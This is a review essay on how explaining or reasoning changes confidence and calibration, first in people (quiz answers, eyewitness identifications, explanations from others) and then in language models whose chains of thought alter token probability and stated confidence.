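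To use Bayes' rule, people need some idea of how easily they could have explained a wrong answer, and they seem to neglect this. Hanczakowski, Butowska and colleagues (2021), in *The dissociations of confidence from accuracy in forced-choice recognition judgments*, found a similar neglect in memory tests where people pick which of two items they have seen before. Strengthening the evidence for the item people had seen generally changed their confidence, but strengthening the evidence for the wrong item changed their accuracy and not their confidence. In an older experiment that they describe, Endel Tulving showed people halves of photographs and later asked them to pick out the halves they had studied. People did 19 percentage points better when the wrong option came from a new photograph than when it was the missing half of another photograph they had studied, but their confidence in their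 correct answers was about the same.

### Two ways a rise can do harm

An unjustified rise in confidence can worsen calibration alone, or both calibration and resolution. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, rating 50 answers at 60% and 50 at 80%. They get 30 of the first group and 40 of the second right, so they are perfectly calibrated. The table shows three ways explaining might change their ratings. Lower is better for the Brier score and its calibration term, and higher is better for its resolution term.

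| | Lower-rated answers | Higher-rated answers | Mean confidence | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 50 at 60%, 30 right | 50 at 80%, 40 right | 70% | 0 | .010 | .200 |
| Every answer rises 10 points | 50 at 70%, 30 right | 50 at 90%, 40 right | 80% | .010 | .010 | .210 |
| Five wrong answers rise 30 points, all others 10 | 45 at 70%, 30 right | 55 at 90%, 40 right | 81% | .017 | .001 | .226 |
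| Explaining helps tell right from wrong | 50 at 50%, 25 right | 50 at 90%, 45 right | 70% | 0 | .040 | .170 |

An equal rise on every answer leaves this person overconfident by ten points but just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who knew this could recover the original ratings by subtracting ten points. When wrong answers rise more, no such correction works. Answers rated 70% are now right 67% of the time and answers rated 90% are right 73% of the time, so the ratings barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, mean confidence hasn't changed, but the ratings have become much more useful.

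In Hardy and colleagues' geology test, explaining changed neither mean confidence nor resolution. But some questions seem likely to produce the damage in the third row. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, compared ordinary quiz questions with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In two studies, with 59 and 90 students in Heidelberg, students were about as confident in their wrong answers to the puzzles as in their right answers to the quiz questions. On the puzzles, they were still surer of right answers than of wrong ones, but by less than on the quiz. The puzzles were not detectably harder, so difficulty doesn't explain this.

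Mata did not ask anyone to explain an answer. But "ten cents" is easy to explain, since a dollar and ten cents make $1.10, while "five cents" takes some algebra. If the wrong answers to a question are easier to explain than the right ones, finding an easy explanation should lower confidence.

Cases like this are exceptions. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, a review of research on perception, Rahnev (2026) notes that most things that make people more accurate also make them more confident. Experiments that raise confidence without raising accuracy are fairly rare, and their effects are often moderate. In one exception from outside perception, which resembles explaining, Gill and colleagues (1998) found that people with a richer mental picture of someone were more confident in predicting that person's answers to a questionnaire, but no more accurate.

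### Eyewitnesses at the first test

Courts have to decide how far to trust another person's confidence. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions in the United States, and mistaken eyewitnesses had contributed to more than 70% of them. Several American courts responded by telling jurors to put little trust in a witness's confidence.

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that these courts overlooked the difference between a witness's confidence at the first identification and at the trial. Brandon Garrett examined DNA cases with mistaken eyewitnesses and found that all of these witnesses were highly confident in court, though most had been unsure at the start. Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton as her rapist at his trial in 1985, but she had first looked at police photographs for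 nearly five minutes before saying "I think this is the guy". Cotton was innocent and spent more than ten years in prison.

Researchers study this by staging a crime, often on video, and then showing witnesses a lineup. A lineup contains a suspect and several "fillers", similar-looking people the police know are innocent. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells, witnesses who picked someone with 0–20% confidence were right 27% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 85% of the time.

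These figures count every choice of a filler as an error, but fillers are never put on trial, so a court needs to know how often witnesses are right when they pick the suspect. Wixted and Wells worked this out for three experiments from the early 1990s. Identifications at the lowest confidence were right 61% of the time, little better than guessing, and those at the highest were right 97% of the time. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy in these experiments was only .37, but a correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect. If most witnesses are about equally sure, for instance, confidence varies too little to correlate strongly with accuracy. Many reviewers had taken the low correlation as a sign that confidence is of little use to a court.

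The 97% also depends on how often the police have the right suspect. If a highly confident identification is right 97% of the time when half of all suspects are guilty, then by Bayes' rule it would be right about 92% of the time if only a quarter were guilty.

Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to lineups that meet five conditions:

- The lineup has only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out.
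- Someone warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is.
- The witness states their confidence immediately.

High confidence can mislead when the police break these rules. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault he did not commit. He became a suspect because he looked like a composite sketch the victim had helped make, so he was bound to look like the attacker. Wixted and Wells say that when police find a suspect this way, the fillers should resemble the sketch too. Confidence is also a weaker guide when a witness says the culprit is not in the lineup. But low confidence at the first test is a warning however well the police run the lineup.

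The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary in which Laura Mickes, Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund used Wixted and Wells's own analyses to argue that confidence can indicate accuracy even when a lineup breaks the rules. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* (2023) reports that confidence is also related to accuracy in Dutch lineups, so the relationship is not limited to American or British ones.

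### How a witness's confidence grows

After the first test, a witness can become much more confident without learning anything about the crime. If someone tells witnesses who picked the wrong person "Good, you identified the suspect", their confidence rises by about one standard deviation, according to a 2014 meta-analysis that Wixted and Wells cite. Confidence rises less among witnesses who picked the right person. This pattern, in the third row of the table, harms resolution as well as calibration.

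In these experiments, witnesses who got the comment also remember having been more confident when they made the identification. Thompson wrote in 2000 that she had been "completely confident" when she picked out Cotton's photograph. Most witnesses deny that the comment influenced them, but those who deny it are influenced just as much as those who admit it. A court therefore cannot find out how confident a witness originally was by asking later.

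Expecting and preparing for a cross-examination also makes witnesses more confident. This is probably the closest eyewitness research comes to studying people who explain their own answers, although the witnesses may mostly go over the event itself. Wixted and Wells suggest that rehearsing makes the memory seem truer because it becomes more vivid and easier to retrieve. Confidence mostly stayed level when volunteers wrote down a reason for a quiz answer, but a witness preparing for a hostile lawyer has more to rehearse and more reason to defend the identification.

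Simply questioning people more than once may make them more confident. Shaw (1996), in *Increases in Eyewitness Confidence Resulting From Postevent Questioning*, found that earlier forced-choice questions made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Shaw proposes that an answer people have already given comes to mind more easily the next time, and that they take this ease as a sign that it is right. Groncki and colleagues did not find such an effect of ease on eyewitnesses, which raises some doubt about this mechanism, but their studies varied how many things people recalled, not how often they had given the same answer.

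Whatever the mechanism, repeating an answer should hardly change the odds that it is correct. Someone who wrongly said that the robber wore a black jacket will probably say so again, and is about as likely to do so as someone who was right.

### The reasons witnesses give

Witnesses often justify their confidence. Behrman and Richards (2005) analysed 183 real criminal cases and found that about 30% of witnesses mentioned a physical feature of the culprit when explaining their decision. In *Judging guilt and accuracy*, Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) tested how such reasons affect other people. They showed Americans online a series of six-face lineups, each with a red box around the face a witness had supposedly chosen. All participants read how confident the witness was, and some also read a reason, which either mentioned a visible feature or referred to something only the witness could know.

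The table gives participants' average judgements of highly confident witnesses. The 300 participants in the experiment on guilt used a scale from 50% to 100%, and the 240 in the experiment on accuracy used a scale from 0% to 100%.

| What the witness added | Judged chance that the suspect is guilty | Judged accuracy of the identification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79% | 87% |
| A reason nobody else can check, such as "I would never forget him" | 82% | 86% |
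| A visible feature, such as "I remember his nose" | 69% | 64% |

In another experiment, with 480 participants, Dodson and Dobolyi had some witnesses say that they were "100% certain". Mentioning a feature, such as the suspect's nose, lowered judgements of guilt by about as much as before, which suggests that participants weren't simply taking witnesses who mentioned one to be less sure. Dodson and Dobolyi think that participants look at the nose, see that it is ordinary, and conclude that it can't be what told the suspect apart from the others. In a further experiment, mentioning a feature lowered a witness's credibility most when participants could see the whole lineup, less when they saw only the suspect's face, and very little when they saw no face at all.

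Participants were right that an ordinary nose is weak evidence. Police often choose fillers who fit the witness's description, and *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (2026) points out that a description that fits every face in a lineup has limited use. But if right and wrong witnesses give a reason equally often, hearing it should not change how likely a witness is to be right. Participants trusted these witnesses less than witnesses who gave no reason, which would be justified only if witnesses who mention features are right less often. Dodson and Dobolyi could not test this because they had written the witnesses' statements themselves. They cite one study that points the other way, in which people recognised faces more accurately when they remembered a particular feature than when a face merely seemed familiar.

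The participants may also have been too trusting of reasons they couldn't check. A witness who says "I would never forget him" has only restated their confidence, so the statement adds very little. Participants mostly treated it that way and rated these witnesses about the same as witnesses who gave no reason.

People may learn more from watching a witness in person than from reading a written statement. In two of three earlier Dutch experiments, identifications were more often correct when the person running the lineup rated them as reliable. The third found no significant relationship, and all three experiments were small.

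### Explanations from other people

The witnesses' reasons sometimes made listeners less confident, but explanations of a general claim usually make people more confident in it. Tešić and Hahn asked 130 people how confident they were in five claims, such as that quarantines ended the Black Death. Average confidence was 59% among those who read only the claims and 70% among those who also read explanations, for example that uninfected people stayed at home and the rich fled to the country.

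A rise in confidence from 59% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, this is right only if such an explanation is 1.6 times as likely to exist when the claim is true as when it is false. That ratio seems too high for the Black Death claim, since people could have stayed at home whether or not this ended the plague. But Tešić and Hahn did not compare participants' confidence with the truth of the claims, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the rise was too large.

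An explanation also gives listeners evidence about the person who offers it. In other experiments, Tešić and Hahn presented the claims in conversations. For example, a character called Dave made the claim about quarantines and, for some participants, explained it. Dave seemed more reliable when he explained the claim. In their largest experiment, with 959 people, he was either a high school student working on a project or a senior researcher at an institute for global health. The other four claims had similar pairs of speakers. The table gives average confidence in the claims and the change in the odds calculated from these averages.

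| Speaker | Claim only | Claim and explanation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 49% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Expert | 65% | 70% | 1.3 |

Explaining helped novices more than experts, and a novice who explained a claim was almost as convincing as an expert who only asserted it. Tešić and Hahn compare these results to a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which a source either knows the truth and reports it or answers at random. Suppose a listener considers a claim equally likely to be true or false, and thinks that a source who answers at random would make it half the time. If r is the listener's probability that the source knows the truth, their confidence in the claim after hearing it should be (1 + r)/2. If an explanation raises r from .2 to .4 for a student, confidence should rise from 60% to 70%. For a researcher already at .8, r has less room to rise,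 and an increase to .85 would raise confidence only from 90% to 92.5%.

It is reasonable to trust a speaker more for explaining well if people who know a subject are better at explaining it. But things that merely sound knowledgeable can mislead listeners. In a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. Tešić and Hahn suggest that the neuroscience made the explanations seem to come from an expert. Their own study used only explanations that people had rated as good in an earlier study, and they think poor ones might lower confidence in a claim.

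What listeners already know can matter more than a speaker's explanation. Some participants wrote that they would have said the same thing about how vaccines work, and they rated the speaker as reliable whether or not he explained the claim.

### Rules for using confidence after an explanation

**It is best to record confidence before asking for reasons or giving feedback.** The evidence for doing so before feedback is strong, at least for eyewitnesses. The evidence for doing so before asking for reasons is much weaker, because people's confidence in their own answers usually changes little when they explain them. But an early rating takes little effort, and a second rating after the explanation will show whether confidence changed.

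The rule is for people who want an accurate record of someone's confidence. People who want to make a better judgement may instead benefit from listing reasons for and against each option before committing to an answer, as the Oregon volunteers did.

When someone becomes surer of an answer without new evidence, their earlier confidence rating is the better guide to whether they are right. This is well supported for eyewitnesses. It probably holds more widely, because repeating an answer is weak evidence that it is correct, but few researchers have tested it elsewhere. A low first rating should count as a warning even if the person later becomes certain.

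People can check how much an explanation should count by trying to explain a plausible alternative and comparing the two. If the alternative is just as easy to explain, the first explanation should not change anyone's confidence. There is good evidence that this helps when people are assigned a possibility to explain, but the evidence is mixed when they chose the answer themselves. No one has tested whether teaching people the Bayesian comparison improves their confidence ratings.

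Failing to explain an answer is a reason to doubt it only when someone who was right could usually explain it. Someone who has solved a puzzle correctly can normally say how, so being unable to explain the solution is a bad sign. But people can recognise a face correctly without being able to say what they recognised, so a witness's failure to give a reason is only weak grounds for doubt. This follows from Bayes' rule but has no direct experimental support.

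Qualifications and a record of correct answers are better evidence of a speaker's reliability than an explanation, because a plausible story is easier to produce on demand. Tešić and Hahn found that listeners trust speakers more for explaining, so listeners need a separate check like these, but the experiments did not test whether using one makes listeners more accurate.

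## Language models that reason before they answer

When someone asks a language model such as GPT-4o a question, it can answer straight away or first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that leads up to the answer. Users can ask for a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to write one every time. Chains of thought usually make answers more accurate. They also closely resemble explanations, so they might raise a model's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

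### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer in several ways. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probability of the letter it picks, called the token probability. They can also ask the model how confident it is, which is called its stated confidence. Or they can run the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten runs end in "Rome", agreement is 70%.

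Measures of a model's confidence can differ a lot. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested three models from 2024 on 187 questions about cause and effect. Mistral Large 2 gave 86% of its answers a confidence score of at least 95 out of 100. When the researchers told it to think again carefully, without asking for a score first, it kept only 13% of its answers. When a similar instruction came after the request for a score, it kept 98%. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a score of 100, though they got at most 70% right. Token probability only partly accounted for the scores and the changes of answer.

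Most studies of models measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model rates 50 answers at 90% and gets 40 right, and rates another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, the gaps are ten points and zero, so the ECE is .05. Many studies measure resolution with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of .5 means no resolution and 1 means perfect resolution.

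### Seven models with and without a chain of thought

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. One prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, and the other told them to think step by step, in at least three steps, before giving the letter. The researchers compared the token probability of the chosen letter under the two prompts.

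All seven models were more accurate and had higher mean confidence with a chain of thought. Better accuracy could justify some of the rise in confidence, but confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because the models were already surer of their right answers and confidence can't go above 100%. The two prompts also produce different sets of wrong answers, since reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others.

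To deal with this, Fu and colleagues looked separately at the questions on which a model chose the same option under both prompts. Accuracy on these questions must be the same, so any difference in ECE must come from the confidence. The table gives the ECE for each model.

| Model | All questions: direct answer | All questions: chain of thought | Same option: direct answer | Same option: chain of thought |
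|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .11 | .28 | .06 | .21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | .11 | .29 | .06 | .21 |
| Mistral 7B | .31 | .38 | .22 | .29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | .23 | .24 | .17 | .19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | .22 | .30 | .14 | .23 |
| GPT-4o mini | .21 | .18 | .12 | .14 |
| GPT-4o | .13 | .11 | .07 | .09 |

On all questions, the error rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI, probably because their accuracy improved by more than their confidence. On the questions with the same option, it rose for all seven. It more than tripled for the Llama models but rose by only .02 for Gemma and the two OpenAI models. Brier scores on these questions got worse for six models and did not change for GPT-4o. The direction of the effect is therefore consistent, but its size varies too much to predict the rise for a model that Fu and colleagues did not test, and five of the seven they did test were small.

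Confidence rose in almost every subject, and most in the sciences. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, a chain of thought barely changed accuracy and sometimes lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

Two examples show that the probabilities can still carry some information. In one, a model was asked which of four things is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Its reasoning wrongly listed the correct answer, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, but it chose that answer anyway, with a probability about ten percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In the other, a model reasoned coherently but mistakenly and gave its wrong answer a probability of 94%, whereas the probability after correct reasoning was typically above 99%. Fu and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so they only illustrate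 what can happen.

### Why token probability rises

After a chain of thought, the model predicts its answer from both the question and its own text. Suppose that a model reasons about where the Sabines lived, and that its text argues for Rome in 60% of runs and for India in 40%. By the end of any one run, the text has made its conclusion so plain that the next word is almost certain, at 99%. The probability that the model answers "Rome" is

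P(Rome | question) = Σ P(text | question) × P(Rome | question, text)

where the sum runs over all the texts it might write. This comes to .6 × .99 + .4 × .01, or about 60%. But a researcher who looks at a single run sees 99%, whichever answer the run arrived at. The 99% is a perfectly good estimate of which word comes next. It is just not an estimate of whether the argument is right. Counting the answers from many runs would recover the 60%.

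Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this "implicit answer conditioning" and tested it in models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 chains of thought that mentioned the eventual answer, blanked out every mention and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Blanking out the answer raised the score from .14 to .48, close to the .50 that the model got without a chain of thought. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to .21. This is good evidence for the explanation, because only the text before the answers changed. The results were less clear for maths questions, where blanking out random tokens did a lot of damage, perhaps because it broke the calculations.

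They also compared the three ways of reading confidence in a model answering without a chain of thought, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason. For the second, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of "yes". The table gives the ranking scores.

| Questions | Measure | No chain of thought | Prompt to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
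| Maths with images | Token probability | .432 | .219 | .011 |
| Maths with images | Probability of "yes" | .473 | .557 | .291 |
| Maths with images | Agreement across ten runs | .345 | .684 | .767 |
| Pet breeds | Token probability | .710 | .231 | .120 |
| Pet breeds | Probability of "yes" | .709 | .314 | .538 |
| Pet breeds | Agreement across ten runs | .525 | .264 | .223 |

Token probability became much less useful with reasoning, and almost useless in the model trained to reason. An equal rise for every answer would not have changed the ranking, so the rises must have been uneven or brought most answers close to 100%. Agreement did best on the maths questions. Welch and colleagues recommend it, and it remained useful on their other two sets of questions, but it was only about half as useful on the pet photographs. Reasoning does not help with naming a breed, and accuracy there fell slightly.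 Agreement will also be perfect when a model makes the same mistake every time. Koriat's account of human confidence, in which people are surest of the answer they would give most consistently, has the same weakness.

Longer chains of thought do not cause the rise in confidence. Welch and colleagues found that models were less confident when their chains of thought were longer, probably because they write more about harder questions. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that uses token probabilities to pick the best of several chains of thought, and found that much of what it detects is which chains are short.

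The wording of the reasoning may also matter. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found that phrases such as "answer wait let" were associated with higher token probability, and phrases for checking work, such as "let check", with lower. (The phrases read oddly because the researchers had removed common words.) When they told seven models to avoid the phrases associated with high confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell for six and stayed the same for one. They take this as evidence that the phrases cause overconfidence. However, telling the models to *use* the phrases also lowered the ECE for five of the seven, so the instruction itself may have been responsible.

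### Models trained to reason

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, seem to contradict Fu and colleagues. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on six sets of questions. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration and resolution. On a set of trivia questions, for example, the ECE was .129 for the ordinary model Qwen2.5 and .042 for a reasoning model built from it, although the two were about equally accurate. (The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical in every column. This is probably a copying error, so a few of the 33 may be wrong.)

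The most obvious difference between the studies is that Yoon and colleagues used stated confidence. Each model picked one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Stated confidence avoids the problem with the next word, because the model has to judge the answer instead of producing it. The results from Welch and colleagues support this explanation. On the maths questions, a prompt to reason halved the score for token probability and raised the score for the "yes" question.

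The two studies also used different comparison groups. Fu and colleagues compared a chain of thought with none. Yoon and colleagues told every model, including the ordinary ones, to reason step by step, so they compared two kinds of chain of thought. When they cut the reasoning short at various points, they found that the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily with more reasoning. The ordinary models' calibration did not, and on one set of factual questions their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning. The two studies therefore roughly agree on the effect of prompting an ordinary model for a chain of thought.

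Training can't fully explain why reasoning models are better calibrated. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model working through a question, and their calibration improved on both sets of factual questions. One model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the trivia questions fell from .150 to .029. Welch and colleagues also found that training a model to reason made its token probabilities less well calibrated.

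The content of the reasoning seems to matter more. Reasoning models often consider other answers and go back to check their work, while an ordinary model's chain of thought usually goes straight to its conclusion. To test whether this matters, Yoon and colleagues had another model edit one reasoning model's chains of thought, then asked the reasoning model again for an answer and a confidence rating. The table gives the results for trivia questions and for a harder set of factual questions.

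| Reasoning text | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Harder questions: ECE | Harder questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | .042 | .782 | .195 | .749 |
| No thoughts about its own confidence | .063 | .763 | .187 | .718 |
| No phrases such as "maybe" | .109 | .837 | .262 | .784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | .161 | .734 | .341 | .728 |
| No reasoning | .150 | .689 | .359 | .618 |

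When the alternatives were removed from the model's reasoning, the text argued for only one answer, and the model was about as badly calibrated as when it hadn't reasoned at all. Accuracy barely differed between the edited versions. People show the same pattern when they explain either one or both outcomes of a football game. Explaining only one outcome is a poor basis for confidence, and considering a rival outcome improves it. Yoon and colleagues tested this directly, but on only one model.

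Removing the words of doubt made the model overconfident, but its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. It almost always chose either 95% or 65%. The answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% were mostly wrong, so someone who knew this could correct for the overconfidence.

### More reasoning effort

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. If considering alternatives improves calibration, reasoning for longer might improve it further. Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve calibration. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

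Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On average, more effort made the models more accurate and their stated confidence better calibrated. Calibration improved mainly where accuracy rose, as on a set of graduate-level science questions. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and the ECE got worse. A model usually can't work out a fact it doesn't know by reasoning, so extra effort on such questions may only make it surer of a guess.

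Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the model's mean confidence. That confidence rose from low to high effort, by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. In the research on stated confidence, this result comes closest to showing that reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. It doesn't contradict the average improvement, because this group leaves out every mistake that more reasoning corrected.

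In later models, reasoning effort has mostly had small effects on calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Brier scores in the GPT-5 family were .141 at low effort, .117 at the standard setting and .121 at high effort. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) found that more effort slightly improved GPT-5.4's calibration on tasks with images, but the gain from medium to high was small and the model remained overconfident. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which asked models for ranges around numerical forecasts, more effort generally improved the ranges but did very little for GPT-5.1, one of the stronger models. The subtitle of *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) says that extra reasoning "doesn't always" help. On this evidence, raising the effort does not reliably improve confidence ratings, but it usually doesn't make them worse.

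Some papers reach a more pessimistic conclusion on weaker evidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident the longer it reasoned, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites this as evidence that reasoning worsens calibration. But Lacombe and colleagues gave models statements from climate reports and asked them to guess how much confidence the climate scientists had assigned to each. A model could misjudge other people's confidence while being well calibrated about its own answers.

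Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, offer a theory that closely resembles Koehler's. They suggest that a model adopts a hypothesis in its first few words, and that each later sentence is then likely to agree with the ones before it. The argument becomes more consistent and the model more confident, but the answer is no more likely to be right than it was at the start. The theory is plausible, but their data don't support it. They used 47 trick questions and had results at different levels of effort for only one small model, whose ECE fell from .104 with light reasoning to .015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every level. These results contradict each other, because the ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

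### Confidence before and after an answer

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, let them answer, and then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly every setting, the second rating was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gains were modest and largest in maths.

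Logic questions were an exception for Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), its ECE on them rose from .341 before answering to .472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from .767 to .695. This means its confidence ratings matched its accuracy less closely and were less useful for telling which answers to trust.

A model's confidence ratings before and after it attempts a problem can properly differ, because they measure different things. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. Before it starts, 60% is the right rating. Once it has written a solution, the rating should depend on that solution, and might reasonably be 90% if every step checks out or 20% if two steps conflict. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point and recommends training the first rating against how often the model solves the problem, and the second against whether this particular answer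 is correct.

Models also seem to have information about their accuracy that their confidence ratings don't reflect. Kale trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of five open models to predict whether an answer was correct. On factual and logic questions, the classifiers had little more than half the calibration error of the models' stated confidence. If a model's ratings omit some of what it could report, an unchanged rating after reasoning is weak evidence that nothing relevant changed.

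A model's stated confidence can hardly change even when its answer does. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) put models under pressure to change their answers to questions about images, in some cases by repeating the same assertion three times. The models often gave up correct answers, but no model's mean stated confidence changed by more than .079 under any kind of pressure. Gemini 3.8 Flash's mean was .982 before one kind and .978 after it.

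Asking a model to review its own reasoning has had mixed results. Mei and colleagues gave each chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. A neutral request tended to increase overconfidence. A request to find flaws improved the calibration of DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Calibration improved most on the hardest questions, and on one easier set the strictest request slightly worsened it. One would expect this pattern if looking for flaws simply lowered every rating, because that helps most where a model is most overconfident.

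### Answers that look like the model's own

Models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models MMLU questions with one option given as the answer, in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's. They then asked how confident the model was in that answer. On average, confidence was 18 points higher for answers in the model's part when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose from a scale of words. The researchers tested all four options for each question this way, so the models' knowledge can't explain the difference.

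This resembles the card trick in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen, except that the models did not have to give reasons. Attributing an answer to the model seems to be enough to produce the effect. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as though the user had written it and then ask for a rating. Doing so improved calibration in most cases.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related result for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The model's confidence fell about as much when researchers replaced its wrong answer with the right one as when they replaced it with a different wrong answer. Its confidence depended on which answer it had committed to, and whether the answer was correct made little difference.

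Models can also be too confident in several rival answers at once. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asked another small model, Qwen3-8B, to rate rival answers to the same question one at a time. The ratings often added up to more than 100%, especially when the model had got the question wrong. A high rating for one answer means little if its rivals would get high ratings too, as the Ohio students who judged quiz options separately showed.

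In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about causes. Their confidence rose sharply in the answers they eventually agreed on. A model that defended its original answer did not become less confident, and one that switched often became surer of its opponent's answer than it had been of its own. Heath and Gonzalez found something similar when people talked decisions over. For the models, though, discussion also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence.

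### What users make of a model's explanations

Most users never see a token probability, so they have to judge whether a model is right from its answer and explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 Americans could do this. Each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models had chosen their answers before writing the explanations.

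The participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. When they read the models' ordinary explanations, their AUROC was about .59 or .60, compared with about .75 to .78 for the models' token probabilities. They were also overconfident in the answers to multiple-choice questions. The questions were hard because the researchers had chosen them to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice ones right. People may do better with everyday questions.

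In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Long explanations had a median of about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones about 24 to 34. A third version gave no explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of .54 for long explanations and .57 for none. Encouraging comments similarly raise eyewitnesses' confidence without improving its resolution.

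Participants were less confident in an answer when the explanation began "I am not sure", and more confident when it began "I am sure". The researchers calculated that calibration and resolution would both have improved if people had seen only the wording that matched the model's token probability for each answer. However, the answers people gave to the multiple-choice questions after reading the model's would not have been more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects, so they couldn't identify the right answer even when they realised that the model was probably wrong.

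The token probabilities in this study came from models that answered directly. If someone matched the wording of the explanations to probabilities read after a chain of thought, the explanations would express high confidence in nearly every answer.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Fu and colleagues cite Koehler's review and write that people consistently become more confident in an answer when they explain it. That overstates the human evidence, because the rise is well established only when an experimenter assigns the possibility to be explained. Fu and colleagues ran no human experiment, and they call the parallel between people and models a qualitative analogy. They say that a matched study of the two would be valuable.

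The analogy is weakest for token probability, which is the measure they used. A person reading an essay that argues for Rome could predict with near certainty that its last line will name Rome, without believing the argument. A token probability after a chain of thought is a similar prediction, closer to a person's judgement of how consistent an argument is than to their judgement of whether it is true. People do seem to confuse the two, as jurors may when the evidence forms a good story. In people this is a mistake about the evidence. A model that gives 99% to the next word has made no mistake, and the error lies with whoever reads the figure as the chance that the answer is right.

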